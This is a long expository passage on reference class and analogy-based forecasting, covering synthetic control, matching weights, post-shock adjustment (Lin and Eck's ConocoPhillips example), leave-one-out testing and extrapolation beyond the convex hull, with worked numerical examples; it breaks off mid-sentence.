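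In *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021) interviewed 76 project managers about what makes projects similar and identified six key properties. They then tested the method on 52 real projects, correcting each plan by the errors made on similar past projects. Matching on more properties made the forecasts more accurate, but it left fewer projects in each reference class and made the results less reliable. Accuracy also depended on how the properties interacted, so ranking them one at a time may not reveal the best combination. With only 52 projects, the best combination in this sample may not be the best elsewhere.

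### How people pick analogies

Asking experts which cases are similar works only if they notice the similarities that matter. Thomas Gilovich's *Seeing the past in the present* (1981) gives reason to doubt that they do. In one experiment, students recommended a response to a fictional international crisis. Some read a version with details that recalled the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars, while others read one with details that recalled Vietnam, such as refugees in small boats. The details had no bearing on the right policy, but students who read the Second World War version favoured stronger intervention.

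More structure can help. In *Structured analogies in forecasting*, Green proposed asking experts to list as many analogies as they can, rate how similar each is to the target, and match each analogy's outcome to one of the target's possible outcomes. An administrator, rather than the experts, then derives the forecast from these answers.

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, compared experts' unaided judgment with structured analogies for forecasting decisions made in eight conflicts. Unaided judgment was right 32 percent of the time, little better than chance, and structured analogies were right 46 percent of the time. Accuracy was 60 percent among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Letting the experts collaborate did not help. The 60 percent figure may partly reflect who those experts were, since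 people with relevant experience might have forecast better by any method. Eight conflicts is also a small sample.

Confidence is a poor guide to which expert to trust. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, an article about related research on conflicts, reports that 28 percent of high-confidence forecasts were accurate, compared with 41 percent of low-confidence ones.

The procedure also depends on how the forecaster describes the target. Green and Armstrong later applied it to what they called "alarm over dangerous manmade global warming". Calling the target an alarm encourages comparison with false alarms before anyone has rated any cases. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), liked the general approach but found the execution "disturbingly flawed".

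### How the choice of traits permits cherry-picking

A forecaster who wants a particular answer can often find a list of traits that produces it. The forum post *By what metric do you judge a reference class* makes this point about reference classes in general. Synthetic control still leaves the analyst some of this freedom, because an algorithm chooses the weights on the past cases but the analyst chooses what it matches on. Some published studies match on every earlier outcome, some on the average, and some on a few selected dates.

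Ferman, Pinto and Possebom (2018), in *Cherry Picking with Synthetic Controls*, measured how much freedom this leaves. They simulated 20 cases, one of which received a treatment with no effect. They then built a synthetic control in seven ways, matching on:

- all earlier outcomes
- the first three-quarters of them
- the first half
- odd-numbered dates
- even-numbered dates
- the average
- the first, middle and last dates

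For each list they ran the usual placebo test, which repeats the analysis for each of the other cases as if that case had received the treatment. The result counts as significant at the 5 percent level if the treated case has the largest ratio of prediction error after treatment to prediction error before it.

At the 5 percent significance level, any one list of matching traits gives a false positive 5 percent of the time. With 12 periods before treatment, at least one of the seven lists gave a false positive about 14 percent of the time at that level, and about 25 percent of the time at the 10 percent level. The 14 percent rate is well above the 5 percent expected if the lists were interchangeable, but below the 30 percent expected if they were unrelated. Having 400 earlier periods barely lowered the rates. Ferman and colleagues repeated the exercise with invented treatments in US survey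 data on wages and employment. With 12 earlier periods, at least one list gave a false positive at the 5 percent level between 13 and 26 percent of the time, even when they counted only lists that fit the earlier data well.

Matching on the average and matching on three dates were clearly worse than using the other lists. In the simplest simulation, only one untreated case resembled the treated one, so it should have received all the weight. With 12 earlier periods, matching on the average put more than 80 percent of the weight on the wrong cases, and matching on three dates misplaced more than 45 percent. The other lists misplaced 23 to 32 percent. An average leaves out the ups and downs that distinguish one case from another. Dropping these two lists reduced the false positives, especially with long records, but did not eliminate them.

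Ferman and colleagues also re-examined a study of how oil and gas discoveries affected national income. For Equatorial Guinea, they found a significant effect with all 14 lists of traits they tried. For Ecuador, they found one with only two lists, although all 14 fit the earlier data well. The original study used neither of those two, but an analyst who reported just one of them would have seemed to have solid evidence of an effect.

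A forecast of a future transition usually involves no significance test, but the freedom to choose which traits to match on can still change the prediction. Twelve candidate traits allow 4,095 different lists. The forecaster also knows how every past case turned out, so they can see which lists favour which answer.

### Limiting the choice

The forecaster can rule out many lists of traits by writing down how each trait would change the outcome. "Needs new wiring" passes this test because an electrician's visit adds cost and delay. "Invented in America" fails unless the forecaster can say what about America mattered, and then that is the trait to measure.

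Forecasters can then use past outcomes to estimate how much weight each trait deserves. Synthetic control normally weights both cases and traits, and chooses the trait weights so that the synthetic case tracks the real one before the change. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) applies a similar idea to companies, choosing peer groups whose predicted distribution of sales comes closest to the actual one. Companies report sales every year, so this approach has plenty of data. But with a dozen transitions and ten traits, some set of trait weights will almost always fit the past outcomes by luck. A leave-one-out test, which forecasts each past case from the others, can detect this, but only if the forecaster re-estimates the trait weights each time without using the case being forecast.

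Fixing the list in advance also limits the temptation to search for traits that produce a preferred forecast. Ferman and colleagues point out that committing in advance is difficult in studies of past events, because researchers often have all the data before they can register a plan. Forecasters are better placed because nobody knows the target's outcome yet. But they do know the outcomes of the past cases, so they should publish the list before calculating any forecast. Ideally, someone who hasn't studied those outcomes would draw up the list.

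Even an honest forecaster will be unsure whether some traits belong on the list. If two clearly belong and three are doubtful, there are eight defensible lists, and the forecaster can publish all eight forecasts. The doubtful traits hardly matter if the forecasts range from 25 to 32 years, but a range of 12 to 45 would mean that the forecast depends mostly on the choice of list. Agreement among the forecasts is only partly reassuring, because a trait that nobody measured could bias all eight in the same direction.

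Ferman and colleagues likewise recommend reporting several lists, but warn against testing each one separately. Accepting an effect if any list shows it brings back the false positives. Requiring every list to show it is too strict, with a false positive rate below 1 percent in their simulations. They suggest a single test that combines the lists. Averaging the test statistics gave a p-value of 0.03 for Equatorial Guinea, where the result is robust, and 0.31 for Ecuador, where it is fragile. Reviewers have begun to look for such checks. *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* (2026), a form for assessing studies, includes a question on whether synthetic control results are robust to the choice of traits.

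### Requiring a shared mechanism

Two cases can have nearly identical histories and then diverge because different things happen to them. *Déjà vu* describes a method that forecasts a series by searching a reference set for other series with similar past patterns. Applied to natural gas prices, such a search could return some periods that preceded a cold snap and others that preceded a warm spell. Only the first kind helps a forecaster predict how a cold snap would affect the price.

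Jang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What If TSF*, use a matching rule that deals with this. *What If TSF* is a benchmark for testing whether forecasting systems, including language models, respond sensibly to a description of future conditions. It covers the natural gas price, an index of the US dollar and polling for political parties. To judge whether a system's response is realistic, Jang and colleagues look for real cases in which the described condition occurred. A case has to meet three requirements:

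1. Its last 24 observations resemble the target's, after both are measured from their latest value and put on a common scale.
2. Three forecasting models that see only the numerical history make similar forecasts for both.
3. Dated sources show that the same mechanism operated, with comparable timing, scope and roles.

A historical case qualifies only if its history and the forecast from each of the three models all fall within the closest tenth of comparison periods. Similar forecasts mean that the two cases were expected to follow similar paths without the new information, so their later departures from those paths are easier to compare. The rule does not use how the price, index or polling figure moved after the forecast date. Jang and colleagues also remove repeats of the same event, keep at most four cases for each comparison, and mark the comparison as unsupported if they find fewer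 than three.

A historical case must share the mechanism to be included, so numerical resemblance can't make up for a different mechanism, as it could if the mechanism were just another term in a distance measure. In the earlier pool of twelve cases, requiring a match on the relevant trait would have excluded all eleven bad ones, however well they matched on the other ten traits.

The rule is harder to apply to transitions. A long price series offers many periods to compare, but the closest tenth of a dozen transitions is a single case. Deciding whether two transitions share a mechanism also takes judgment, and a vague mechanism such as "makes work cheaper" would fit almost any technology. Jang and colleagues use their matched cases as reference points for grading forecasts, and do not claim that the cases show what would have happened to the target. With a small pool, a forecaster could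 drop the closest-tenth cutoffs but still require a shared mechanism and call a forecast unsupported when too few cases remain.

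## Weighting the past cases

Once a forecaster has a pool and a list of traits, the next choice is how much each past case should count. The methods below all produce a weighted average of past outcomes:

forecast = Σ_j w_j × y_j

Here y_j is the outcome of past case j, such as how much that transition raised output, and w_j is its weight. Unlike the weights in two-way synthetic forecasting, these are never negative, and they sum to one.

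An invented example with three past cases and two traits shows how much the choice of weights can matter.

| Case | First trait | Second trait | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Target | 1 | 1 | ? |

### Equal, nearest-neighbour and kernel weights

The simplest rule gives each of n cases the same weight, w_j = 1/n. For three cases with outcomes 1, 3 and 5, the forecast for the target is (1 + 3 + 5)/3 = 3. With equal weights, the traits affect the forecast only by determining which cases enter the pool.

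Nearest-neighbour matching measures the distance d_j from each case to the target, then gives a weight of 1/m to each of the m closest cases and zero to the rest. Case A is √2, or about 1.4, from the target, while B and C are both √10, or about 3.2, away. With m = 1, all the weight goes to A and the forecast is 1.

Kernel weights fall gradually with distance:

w_j = K(d_j / h) / Σ_k K(d_k / h)

K is a decreasing function, often exp(−u²/2), and h is the bandwidth, which sets how quickly the weights fall. With a bandwidth of 2, A gets a weight of 0.58 and B and C get 0.21 each, for a forecast of 2.3. The forecast is 1.1 with a bandwidth of 1 and 2.8 with a bandwidth of 4. It approaches the nearest neighbour's outcome as the bandwidth shrinks and the equal-weight average as the bandwidth grows. Choosing a bandwidth is therefore much like choosing how narrow a reference class to use, with the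 same trade-off between bias and variance.

### Distances that allow for related traits

Straight-line distance counts near-duplicate traits more than once. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

d_j² = (x_j − t)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x_j − t)

Here x_j and t are the lists of trait values for past case j and for the target. S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each trait varies and how closely the traits move together. For two standardised traits with correlation r, and gaps of a and b between the case and the target, the formula becomes

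d² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose the traits are income and consumption per head, with a correlation of 0.8. One country is a standard deviation above the target on both, and another is a standard deviation above it on income and a standard deviation below it on consumption. The ordinary squared distance from the target is 2 for both countries, but the squared Mahalanobis distance is 1.1 for the first and 10 for the second. The first country's two gaps mostly reflect one difference in wealth, while a difference in wealth doesn't explain why the second has higher income but lower consumption.

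The forecaster has to estimate S from the pool. With a dozen cases and ten traits, the estimate will be very poor, and unless there are more cases than traits, the estimate has no inverse and the formula can't be used.

Propensity-score matching reduces all the traits to a single number. In a study of effects, the score is the probability that a case with traits x undergoes the treatment,

e(x) = P(treated | X = x)

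and the analyst matches cases whose scores are close. A forecaster whose past cases have all had the transition would need a different score, the probability that a case with those traits is a target rather than a member of the pool. Someone with fifty new technologies and two hundred old ones could estimate it by logistic regression, but a single target is far too few. The score also depends most on the traits that best separate new cases from old ones, whether or not they affect the outcome, so it can amplify hidden bias.

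### Synthetic control

A nearest-neighbour forecast uses the individual cases closest to the target. Synthetic control looks for the closest combination of cases, by choosing weights that

minimise ‖t − Σ_j w_j x_j‖², subject to w_j ≥ 0 and Σ_j w_j = 1

The double bars stand for the distance between the target's traits and the weighted average of the past cases' traits. *Synthetic Control* (2026) notes that the two constraints prevent extrapolation.

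The invented example can be solved by hand. Only B has a non-zero first trait, so matching the target's value of 1 requires 4 × w_B = 1, or w_B = 0.25. The second trait gives w_C = 0.25 in the same way, which leaves 0.5 for A. These weights match the target exactly, and the forecast is

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 5 = 2.5

The same three cases have now produced forecasts of 1, 2.5 and 3.

If the target lies outside the convex hull, no set of weights matches it exactly, but inside the hull many sets can match it and give different forecasts. Suppose the pool also contains a case D, with traits (2, 2) and an effect of 7. Giving A and D a weight of one half each also matches the target exactly, but the forecast is 4. Mixtures of the two solutions give every forecast between 2.5 and 4, all with a trait gap of zero. This can happen whenever the pool has at least two more cases than there are traits,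 as it often will if the list of traits is short.

One remedy, which the economists Abadie and L'Hour proposed, is to add a penalty for using distant cases:

minimise (1 − π) × ‖t − Σ_j w_j x_j‖² + π × Σ_j w_j ‖t − x_j‖²

With a small positive π, the method selects A and D, which are both close to the target, over the mixture that includes B and C. With π = 1, it becomes nearest-neighbour matching.

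To weight the traits as well, Klößner and Pfeifer (2016), in *Outside the Box*, use two nested searches. The inner search finds the case weights for a given set of trait weights v_i, by minimising

Σ_i v_i × (t_i − Σ_j w_j x_ji)²

The outer search chooses the trait weights that give the best fit to the target's earlier outcomes.

Klößner and Pfeifer used this procedure to forecast US GDP growth one quarter ahead. Their pool consisted only of copies of the US growth series, shifted back by up to 40 quarters, with no other countries or past transitions. Synthetic control was more accurate than standard forecasting methods in about half of their comparisons. The version they judged best overall missed by 2.73 percentage points on average, compared with 2.76 for a standard time-series model and 2.99 for assuming unchanged growth. However, they tested 180 versions of synthetic control against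 four standard methods, so some version was likely to do well by luck. The exercise shows that the weights can produce competitive forecasts of an ordinary series, but it has little bearing on transitions.

### Combining matching and synthetic control

Nearest-neighbour matching and synthetic control can both go wrong when the pool has no case exactly like the target, but for different reasons. Kellogg, Mogstad and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Matching and Synthetic Control to Tradeoff Biases From Extrapolation and Interpolation*, split the bias of any weighted average into two parts. If f(x) is the expected outcome for a case with traits x, then

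bias = [f(t) − f(Σ_j w_j x_j)] + [f(Σ_j w_j x_j) − Σ_j w_j f(x_j)]

The first bracket is extrapolation bias, which arises when the past cases' weighted average traits differ from the target's. The second is interpolation bias, which arises when a case with those average traits wouldn't have the average outcome.

In the example with A, B and C, synthetic control matches the target's traits exactly, so it has no extrapolation bias. It is right if outcomes change in proportion to traits, since the straight-line rule that fits all three cases,

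f = 1 + x₁/2 + x₂

gives 2.5 for the target. But a curve fits them equally well:

f = 1 + x₁²/8 + x₂²/4

On this curve, the target's expected effect is only about 1.4. Synthetic control is wrong by 1.1 because it averages distant cases across a bend. The nearest neighbour, A, is wrong by 0.4 on the curve but by 1.5 on the straight line. Three cases aren't enough to tell which rule is correct.

Kellogg and colleagues therefore combine the two methods:

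forecast = φ × matching forecast + (1 − φ) × synthetic control forecast

They choose φ, which lies between 0 and 1, by cross-validation, meaning that they test each candidate on data they held back. At several dates before the change, they compute both forecasts for the next period using only earlier data, then compare them with what happened. If M_f and S_f are the matching and synthetic control forecasts in test f, and y_f is the actual value, the best mix is

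φ = Σ_f (M_f − S_f)(y_f − S_f) / Σ_f (M_f − S_f)²

Values of φ below 0 become 0, and values above 1 become 1. Suppose that, in two tests, matching predicts 10 and 12, synthetic control predicts 14 and 16, and the actual value is 13 both times. The numerator is 4 + 12 = 16 and the denominator is 16 + 16 = 32, so φ is 0.5. The combined forecasts are 12 and 14, each wrong by 1, whereas each method alone is wrong by 1 in one test and by 3 in the other. Kellogg and colleagues repeat the calculation for different numbers of neighbours and keep the number with the smallest error.

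They tested the estimator on 13 Spanish regions, using data from Abadie and Gardeazabal's study of the cost of terrorism in the Basque Country. For each region, they matched on traits from the 1960s and predicted GDP per person from 1970 to 1997. The 13 regions did not include the Basque Country, so a good method should have predicted their actual GDP closely. The typical error was $261 per person for the combined estimator, $289 for synthetic control and $496 for matching. For penalised synthetic control, the error was $300 or $526, depending on how the analyst scaled the traits.

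The combined estimator did well mainly by avoiding the worse method. In Navarre, where matching missed by $1,034 and synthetic control by $230, the combination also missed by $230. In Valencia, where matching did better, the combination missed by $171, slightly less than matching alone. But its advantage over synthetic control is modest and was measured in 13 regions of one country. With the best settings for each region, which nobody could have known in advance, the average error would have been $173, so the settings chosen by cross-validation were far from ideal.

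The Spanish data also show that a close fit between the weighted cases and past outcomes doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. Synthetic control reproduced Andalusia's GDP in the 1960s to within $3 but missed its later GDP by $501. For Castile and León, the earlier error was larger, at $28, but the later error was only $81.

In simulations from an earlier version of the paper (Kellogg, Mogstad and colleagues, 2020, *Combining Matching and Synthetic Control to Trade Off Biases*), the combined estimator usually did best. When the simulated regions followed a simpler pattern that suited synthetic control, the combination was slightly worse, because chance errors sometimes led it to put weight on matching.

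Kellogg and colleagues chose φ by testing each mix on the target's own earlier outcomes. A forecaster who wants to predict a transition's effect has to test each mix on the past cases instead.

### Adding past effects to a baseline

Past cases can also correct a forecast instead of replacing it. Lin and Eck (2020), in *Minimizing post-shock forecasting error through aggregation of outside information*, developed a method for forecasting just after a shock, when the forecaster knows it has happened but hasn't yet seen its effect. The method uses an ordinary forecasting model for the target's usual behaviour and adds an estimate of the shock's effect based on past cases.

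Lin and Eck assume that each series follows

y_t = a + b × y_(t−1) + c × x_t + e × D_t + noise

The first three terms are a constant, the influence of the previous value, and the influence of other measured variables x. D_t is 1 in the first period after the shock and 0 otherwise, so e is the shock's effect. Each series has its own values of a, b, c and e. The method has four steps:

1. Collect series that have been through a similar shock and whose response is on record.
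2. Fit the model to each of them. The estimate of e is the gap between the value just after the shock and the value the rest of the model would have predicted.
3. Average the estimated effects.
4. Fit the model to the target's history without the shock term, forecast the next value, and add the average effect.

If a share would normally trade at $45 tomorrow and similar shocks lowered past prices by an average of $5, the forecast is $40.

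Lin and Eck compare three kinds of weights for the third step. The first is equal weights. The second is inverse-variance weights, which favour effects that the data pin down precisely:

w_j = (1/s_j²) / Σ_k (1/s_k²)

where s_j is the standard error of the estimated effect in case j. The third is similarity weights, which come from the synthetic control formula applied to traits of each shock. These weights apply to the estimated effects, whereas ordinary synthetic control applies them to whole outcomes. The past cases therefore don't need to have the same level of output or share price as the target, only a comparable response to the shock.

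### When the adjustment helps

Adding an average of past effects can make a forecast worse. Comparing the forecast's expected squared error with and without the average gives the simplest condition for it to help.

Suppose the target's effect e comes from the same distribution as the past effects, with mean μ and variance σ². Without an adjustment, the forecast misses the whole effect. The expected squared error from the shock is

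E[e²] = μ² + σ²

Now let ê be the average of the past effects. If its expected value is also μ and it is independent of the target, the expected squared error after the adjustment is

E[(e − ê)²] = σ² + Var(ê)

The ordinary errors of the baseline model add the same amount to both. Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves μ² − Var(ê), so the adjustment helps when

μ² > Var(ê)

The average of past cases has a lower expected squared error than a forecast of no effect only if the squared mean effect exceeds the variance of the estimated average. The variance peculiar to the target, σ², adds equally to both errors and cancels, because neither forecast can predict it. A forecaster can therefore meet this condition and still make a large error.

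With independent cases and general weights, the variance is

Var(ê) = Σ_j w_j² × (σ² + s_j²)

For equal weights and equally precise estimates, it is (σ² + s²)/n. (One formula in Lin and Eck's paper divides σ² by n² instead, which doesn't agree with their own general formula.)

Suppose past shocks lowered prices by $5 on average, with a standard deviation of $6, and the forecaster can measure each effect exactly. The squared mean is 25. With one past case, the variance of the average is 36, so relying on a single precedent would be worse than ignoring the shock. The variance falls to 18 with two cases and 9 with four, so the adjustment helps.

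Uneven weights raise the variance. A set of weights is worth about 1/Σw_j² equally weighted cases. In the example with A, B and C, equal weights are worth 3 cases, the synthetic weights are worth 2.7, and the nearest neighbour is worth 1. Similarity weights are worthwhile only if they remove enough bias to make up for this. When ê is biased, the condition becomes

μ² > Var(ê) + bias²

where μ is now the mean effect for a case with the target's traits, and the bias is the gap between μ and the expected value of ê.

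Forecasters don't know μ or σ², so they must estimate both from the pool. Lin and Eck do this with a bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the cases and the model's errors from the data to measure how much the average effect varies. They then adjust the forecast only if the estimated gain is positive.

### What the simulations found

Lin and Eck tested the method on simulated series in which the effect depended partly on 25 traits and averaged about 52. The table gives the average forecast error over 30 runs with ten past cases and little noise in the series. The spread is the standard deviation of the part of the effect that the traits don't explain.

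| Spread of effects | No adjustment | Equal weights | Similarity weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.8 | 15.7 | 15.3 |
| 25 | 51.8 | 24.8 | 26.1 |
| 50 | 58.6 | 40.1 | 47.1 |
| 100 | 82.7 | 72.8 | 89.0 |

When the traits explained most of the variation, both kinds of adjustment removed about two-thirds of the error. When the effects varied widely for other reasons, equal weights still helped a little, but similarity weights did worse than no adjustment. The averages in the last row have standard errors of 9 to 12, so 30 runs are too few to be sure of that ranking.

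The condition above predicts much the same pattern. With a spread of 100, the average of ten equally weighted cases has a variance of about 100²/10, or 1,000, well below the squared mean of about 2,700. The variance would rise above 2,700 if similarity weights reduced the effective number of cases to fewer than 3.7.

Adjusting a forecast with equal weights can also be worse than not adjusting it. When Lin and Eck made the series very noisy, with a spread of 5 in the effects, the average error was 130 without an adjustment, 135 with equal weights and 141 with similarity weights. In further simulations where the traits had no influence on the effects, equal weights often beat similarity weights and otherwise mostly tied with them. Equal weights are therefore a sensible default for a pool of past transitions, whose effects probably vary a great deal for unmeasured reasons, and a forecaster should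 have evidence that the traits matter before choosing other weights.

### ConocoPhillips in March 2020

Lin and Eck also used the method to forecast the share price of the oil company ConocoPhillips on Monday, March 9, 2020. The weekend before, Russia and OPEC had begun an oil price war, and several US states were declaring emergencies over COVID-19. The pool contained the four shocks from the 2008 financial crisis and one that followed an OPEC decision in November 2014.

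The five estimated effects ranged from −$0.92 to −$7.06, with an average of −$4.87. The condition for the adjustment to help was easily met, since the squared mean is about 24 and the variance of the average, estimated from the spread of the five effects, is about 1.2. Even if the shocks of 2008 overlapped so much that the pool held only as much information as two independent cases, the variance would be about 3.

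Wang and Eck repeated the forecast with their postshock software, which chose a somewhat different baseline model. The actual price was $34.07 after adjusting for inflation.

| Forecast | Error in Lin and Eck | Forecast in Wang and Eck | Error in Wang and Eck |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | $9.87 | $44.73 | $10.66 |
| Equal weights | $5.32 | $39.75 | $5.68 |
| Similarity weights | $5.39 | $39.11 | $5.04 |
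| Inverse-variance weights | $5.81 | – | – |

The adjustment removed nearly half the error in both versions. Equal weights did slightly better in the original and similarity weights in the package, so this example doesn't show which is preferable. In the original, similarity weights put 73 percent of the weight on the 2014 shock and 27 percent on one from September 2008, which makes the pool equivalent to only 1.7 equally weighted cases.

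The remaining error was large because this was by far the biggest shock in the share's history. The price fell about $10 below the baseline forecast, and no average of effects between −$0.92 and −$7.06 could have predicted that.

Lin and Eck then treated the day as two simultaneous shocks. They put the 2014 case in a supply pool and the 2008 cases in a demand pool, averaged the effects within each, and added the two averages. With similarity weights, the error fell to $0.41. The same approach in postshock gave $33.18, an error of $0.89. Adding effects can produce a forecast beyond any past case, which suits a transition that combines several earlier ones. But this method is correct only if the shocks are separate and their effects are additive. The supply pool also contained only one case, and Wang and Eck warn that supply and demand effects can't be separated with their data. They came within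 $0.26 by multiplying both effects by 0.9, but they chose the 0.9 themselves and present the result only as a sensitivity check.

### How much depends on the pool

*Volatility Forecasting Using Similarity-based Parameter Correction and Aggregated Shock Information* (Lundquist and Eck, 2024) extended the method from prices to volatility, the size of a price's fluctuations. Wang and Eck include a version of this in postshock and apply it, with three different pools of past cases, to a fund of US financial shares just after the 2016 presidential election. The squared daily return, a rough measure of volatility, was 1.75 thousandths, and the unadjusted forecast was 0.07 thousandths.

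| Pool | Similarity weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 election and two Brexit episodes | 1.52 | 1.31 |
| Elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| All six episodes | 0.78 | 0.90 |

Equal weights came closer to the actual outcome than similarity weights in two of the three pools. Changing the pool moved the forecast much more than changing the weights did. A forecaster who considered only elections, the most obvious class, would have made the least accurate forecast.

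The software adds the same adjustment to every future period, so it can't represent an effect that builds up over decades, as electrification's did. Wang and Eck report that an adjustment that improves one baseline model doesn't necessarily improve another. They describe their examples as illustrations of the software rather than evidence that the adjustment generally makes forecasts more accurate, and they recommend testing it on many forecast dates where possible.

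### The leave-one-out test

Transitions rarely offer many forecast dates, but a forecaster can still practise on the pool. In a leave-one-out test, each past case takes a turn as the target:

1. Remove one past case and hide its outcome.
2. Repeat the whole procedure with the remaining cases, including any choice of trait weights, bandwidth or mix.
3. Forecast the hidden outcome and record the error.
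4. Put the case back, and do the same for every other case.
5. Compare the average error with that of simpler methods, such as equal weights and no adjustment.

We can try this with equal weights on the five ConocoPhillips effects. For example, if we leave out the shock of −$7.06, the other four average −$4.33, an error of $2.74. The average error over all five is $2.31, while assuming no effect gives an average error of $4.87. The adjustment therefore passes the test, and it was the right decision in March 2020.

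A leave-one-out test can show whether a method beats simpler ones and whether matching on traits improves on equal weights. The largest error in this example, $4.94, comes from the mild shock of March 2008, so a forecaster should also ask what made that episode different and whether the target case shares that difference.

Lin and Eck use the leave-one-out test to check their rule for deciding when to adjust. For each of several left-out cases, they record whether the bootstrap recommended the adjustment and whether the adjustment would have helped. In the simulation with the widest spread of effects, the bootstrap recommended similarity weights in 93 percent of runs, but the test estimated that such recommendations were right only 49 percent of the time, so a forecaster would have had good reason to distrust them.

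With a small pool, the test can't reliably separate good methods from lucky ones. If two methods are equally good, the first will still beat the second on at least 8 of 12 past cases about 19 percent of the time. A forecaster who tries twenty methods and reports the best one's error will understate the error to expect. Cases that share a cause make the test too easy. Three of the ConocoPhillips shocks came from September 2008, so when one is left out, two from the same month remain to help predict it.

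The error from the test applies to the target only under exchangeability, the assumption that the target could have been any member of the pool. When this assumption fails, the actual error can be larger, as in the ConocoPhillips forecast, where equal weights gave an error of $5.32, more than any of the five errors in the test.

The test can also overstate a method's error. In the example, A, B and C form a triangle, so each case lies outside the range of the other two when it is left out. Synthetic control then misses by 3 on average, no better than assuming no effect, while equal weights miss by 2. But the target at (1, 1) lies inside the triangle, where synthetic control may well be the most accurate of the three methods. A forecaster should check whether the left-out cases were as hard to match as the target is. If most of them had close neighbours and the target has none, the test measured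 performance on an easier problem than the actual forecast.

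## When the new case lies outside the range of past cases

Forecasts that average past outcomes have a ceiling. Suppose the largest of the past outcomes y_1 to y_n is y_max. Every weight w_j is zero or more, so w_j × y_j can't exceed w_j × y_max. Adding up over all the cases gives

forecast = Σ_j w_j × y_j ≤ Σ_j w_j × y_max = y_max

The last step holds because the weights sum to one. The same argument with the smallest outcome gives a floor. The proof doesn't use the traits, so better traits or closer matching can't raise the ceiling. The ceiling applies to equal, nearest-neighbour and kernel weights, to synthetic control, and to any mixture of them. A method that adds past effects to a baseline can forecast a record level, but the effect it adds can't exceed the largest past effect.

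### One target, four forecasts

In the earlier example, case A had traits (0, 0) and an effect of 1, B had (4, 0) and an effect of 3, and C had (0, 4) and an effect of 5. Suppose the target's traits change from (1, 1) to (6, 6), which is higher than any past case on both traits. The weighted average of the three cases closest to (6, 6) is (2, 2), halfway between B and C, so the synthetic control forecast is (3 + 5)/2 = 4.

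The straight-line rule that fits the three past cases, f = 1 + x₁/2 + x₂, gives 10 for the new case. A curve that also fits them, f = 1 + x₁²/8 + x₂²/4, gives 14.5. A third rule subtracts x₁x₂/5 from the straight line, so that the two traits partly cancel each other. It also fits the three cases exactly, because each has a zero on at least one trait.

| Rule | Target at (1, 1) | Target at (6, 6) |
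|---|---|---|
| Synthetic control | 2.5 | 4 |
| Straight line | 2.5 | 10 |
| Curve | 1.4 | 14.5 |
| Straight line with partly cancelling traits | 2.3 | 2.8 |

The three formulas all match the past cases exactly, so we can't use those cases to choose between them. The forecasts differ little near the past cases, but at (6, 6) the highest is five times the lowest.

Negative weights can match the target's traits, but the forecast still depends on the straight-line trend continuing beyond the past cases. Weights of −2 on A and 1.5 each on B and C give 10, the same as the straight line. These weights also magnify noise. If the past outcomes have independent random errors of equal variance, the forecast's error has 8.5 times the variance of a single case's.

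### The convex hull test

With one trait, the convex hull runs from the lowest past value to the highest. With two, it is the polygon that a rubber band would form around the points. With many traits, listing the hull's faces takes far too long even for a fast computer. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, avoid this by looking for weights that satisfy

w_j ≥ 0, Σ_j w_j = 1 and Σ_j w_j x_j = t

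where x_j and t are the traits of past case j and of the target. Standard linear programming software can tell within seconds whether such weights exist. If they do, the target is inside the hull. For the target at (6, 6), matching the first trait would take a weight of 1.5 on B alone, so the target is outside.

King and Zeng also prove that answers can depend more on the choice of model as the target moves away from the data. Take two models, g₁ and g₂, that make nearly the same prediction at X*, a point in the middle of the data. Suppose their predictions change by at most L₁ and L₂ for each unit of distance. Then

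|g₁(t) − g₂(t)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × ‖t − X*‖

If both limits are 2, the models can differ by up to 4 at a distance of one unit from the data and by up to 40 at ten units. These are maximums, so two models may still agree far from the data, but the data can't guarantee it. The proof also assumes that there are no sudden jumps. This may not hold for a transition that begins when something crosses a threshold, and the models could then disagree even more.

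A confidence interval doesn't show whether the model still holds outside the range of past cases, because its calculation assumes that the model is right. Searching for a better-fitting model doesn't help either, because there are no data near the new case to test it on. In King and Zeng's example, a model in which one more year of education adds $1,000 to a salary also implies that fifty more years would add $50,000.

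King and Zeng applied the test to the State Failure Task Force's data, which cover thousands of country-years. They imagined each autocracy as a full democracy, with its trade, infant mortality and other traits unchanged. Only 17.6 percent of these imagined cases fell inside the hull. When they imagined each full democracy as an autocracy, 53.1 percent did. An autocratic Poland in 1990 fell inside because similar autocracies had existed, but an autocratic Canada in 1996 fell outside.

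A pool of a dozen transitions will cover much less. Suppose the target is perfectly average, with the past cases scattered symmetrically around it. The chance that it lies inside their hull then equals the chance of getting at least k heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin, where n is the number of past cases and k is the number of traits. With 12 cases, the chance is 97 percent for three traits, 50 percent for six and 0.6 percent for ten.

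Passing the test doesn't guarantee a good match, because the hull may have an empty region in the middle. King and Zeng therefore also measure the distance from the target to each past case. They divide the gap on each trait by that trait's range in the data, then average the results. The target at (6, 6) is 1.0 from its nearest neighbours, B and C, which means the gap averages the full range of a trait.

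The test's result also depends on which traits the forecaster includes. A forecaster can bring almost any target inside the hull by dropping the traits on which it is extreme, but if those traits affect the outcome, they become hidden confounders. King and Zeng (2009), replying to critics in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, accept that the test may be too conservative if a researcher's untestable assumptions about the model are correct. A forecaster with a well-supported theory can reasonably make a forecast outside the hull, but should say that it depends on the theory.

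### How quickly close matches run out

Meteorologists ran into this problem when they tried to forecast the weather by finding similar days in the past. In 1969 Edward Lorenz searched five years of twice-daily data on the Northern Hemisphere. He found "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones," as Platzer, Yiou and colleagues (2021) recount in *Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances*.

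Huug van den Dool, another meteorologist, explained why in 1994. Suppose two randomly chosen states of the atmosphere have a probability α of being close on any one independent trait. They are then close on all D traits with probability α^D. The chance that at least one of L past states is close to today's is

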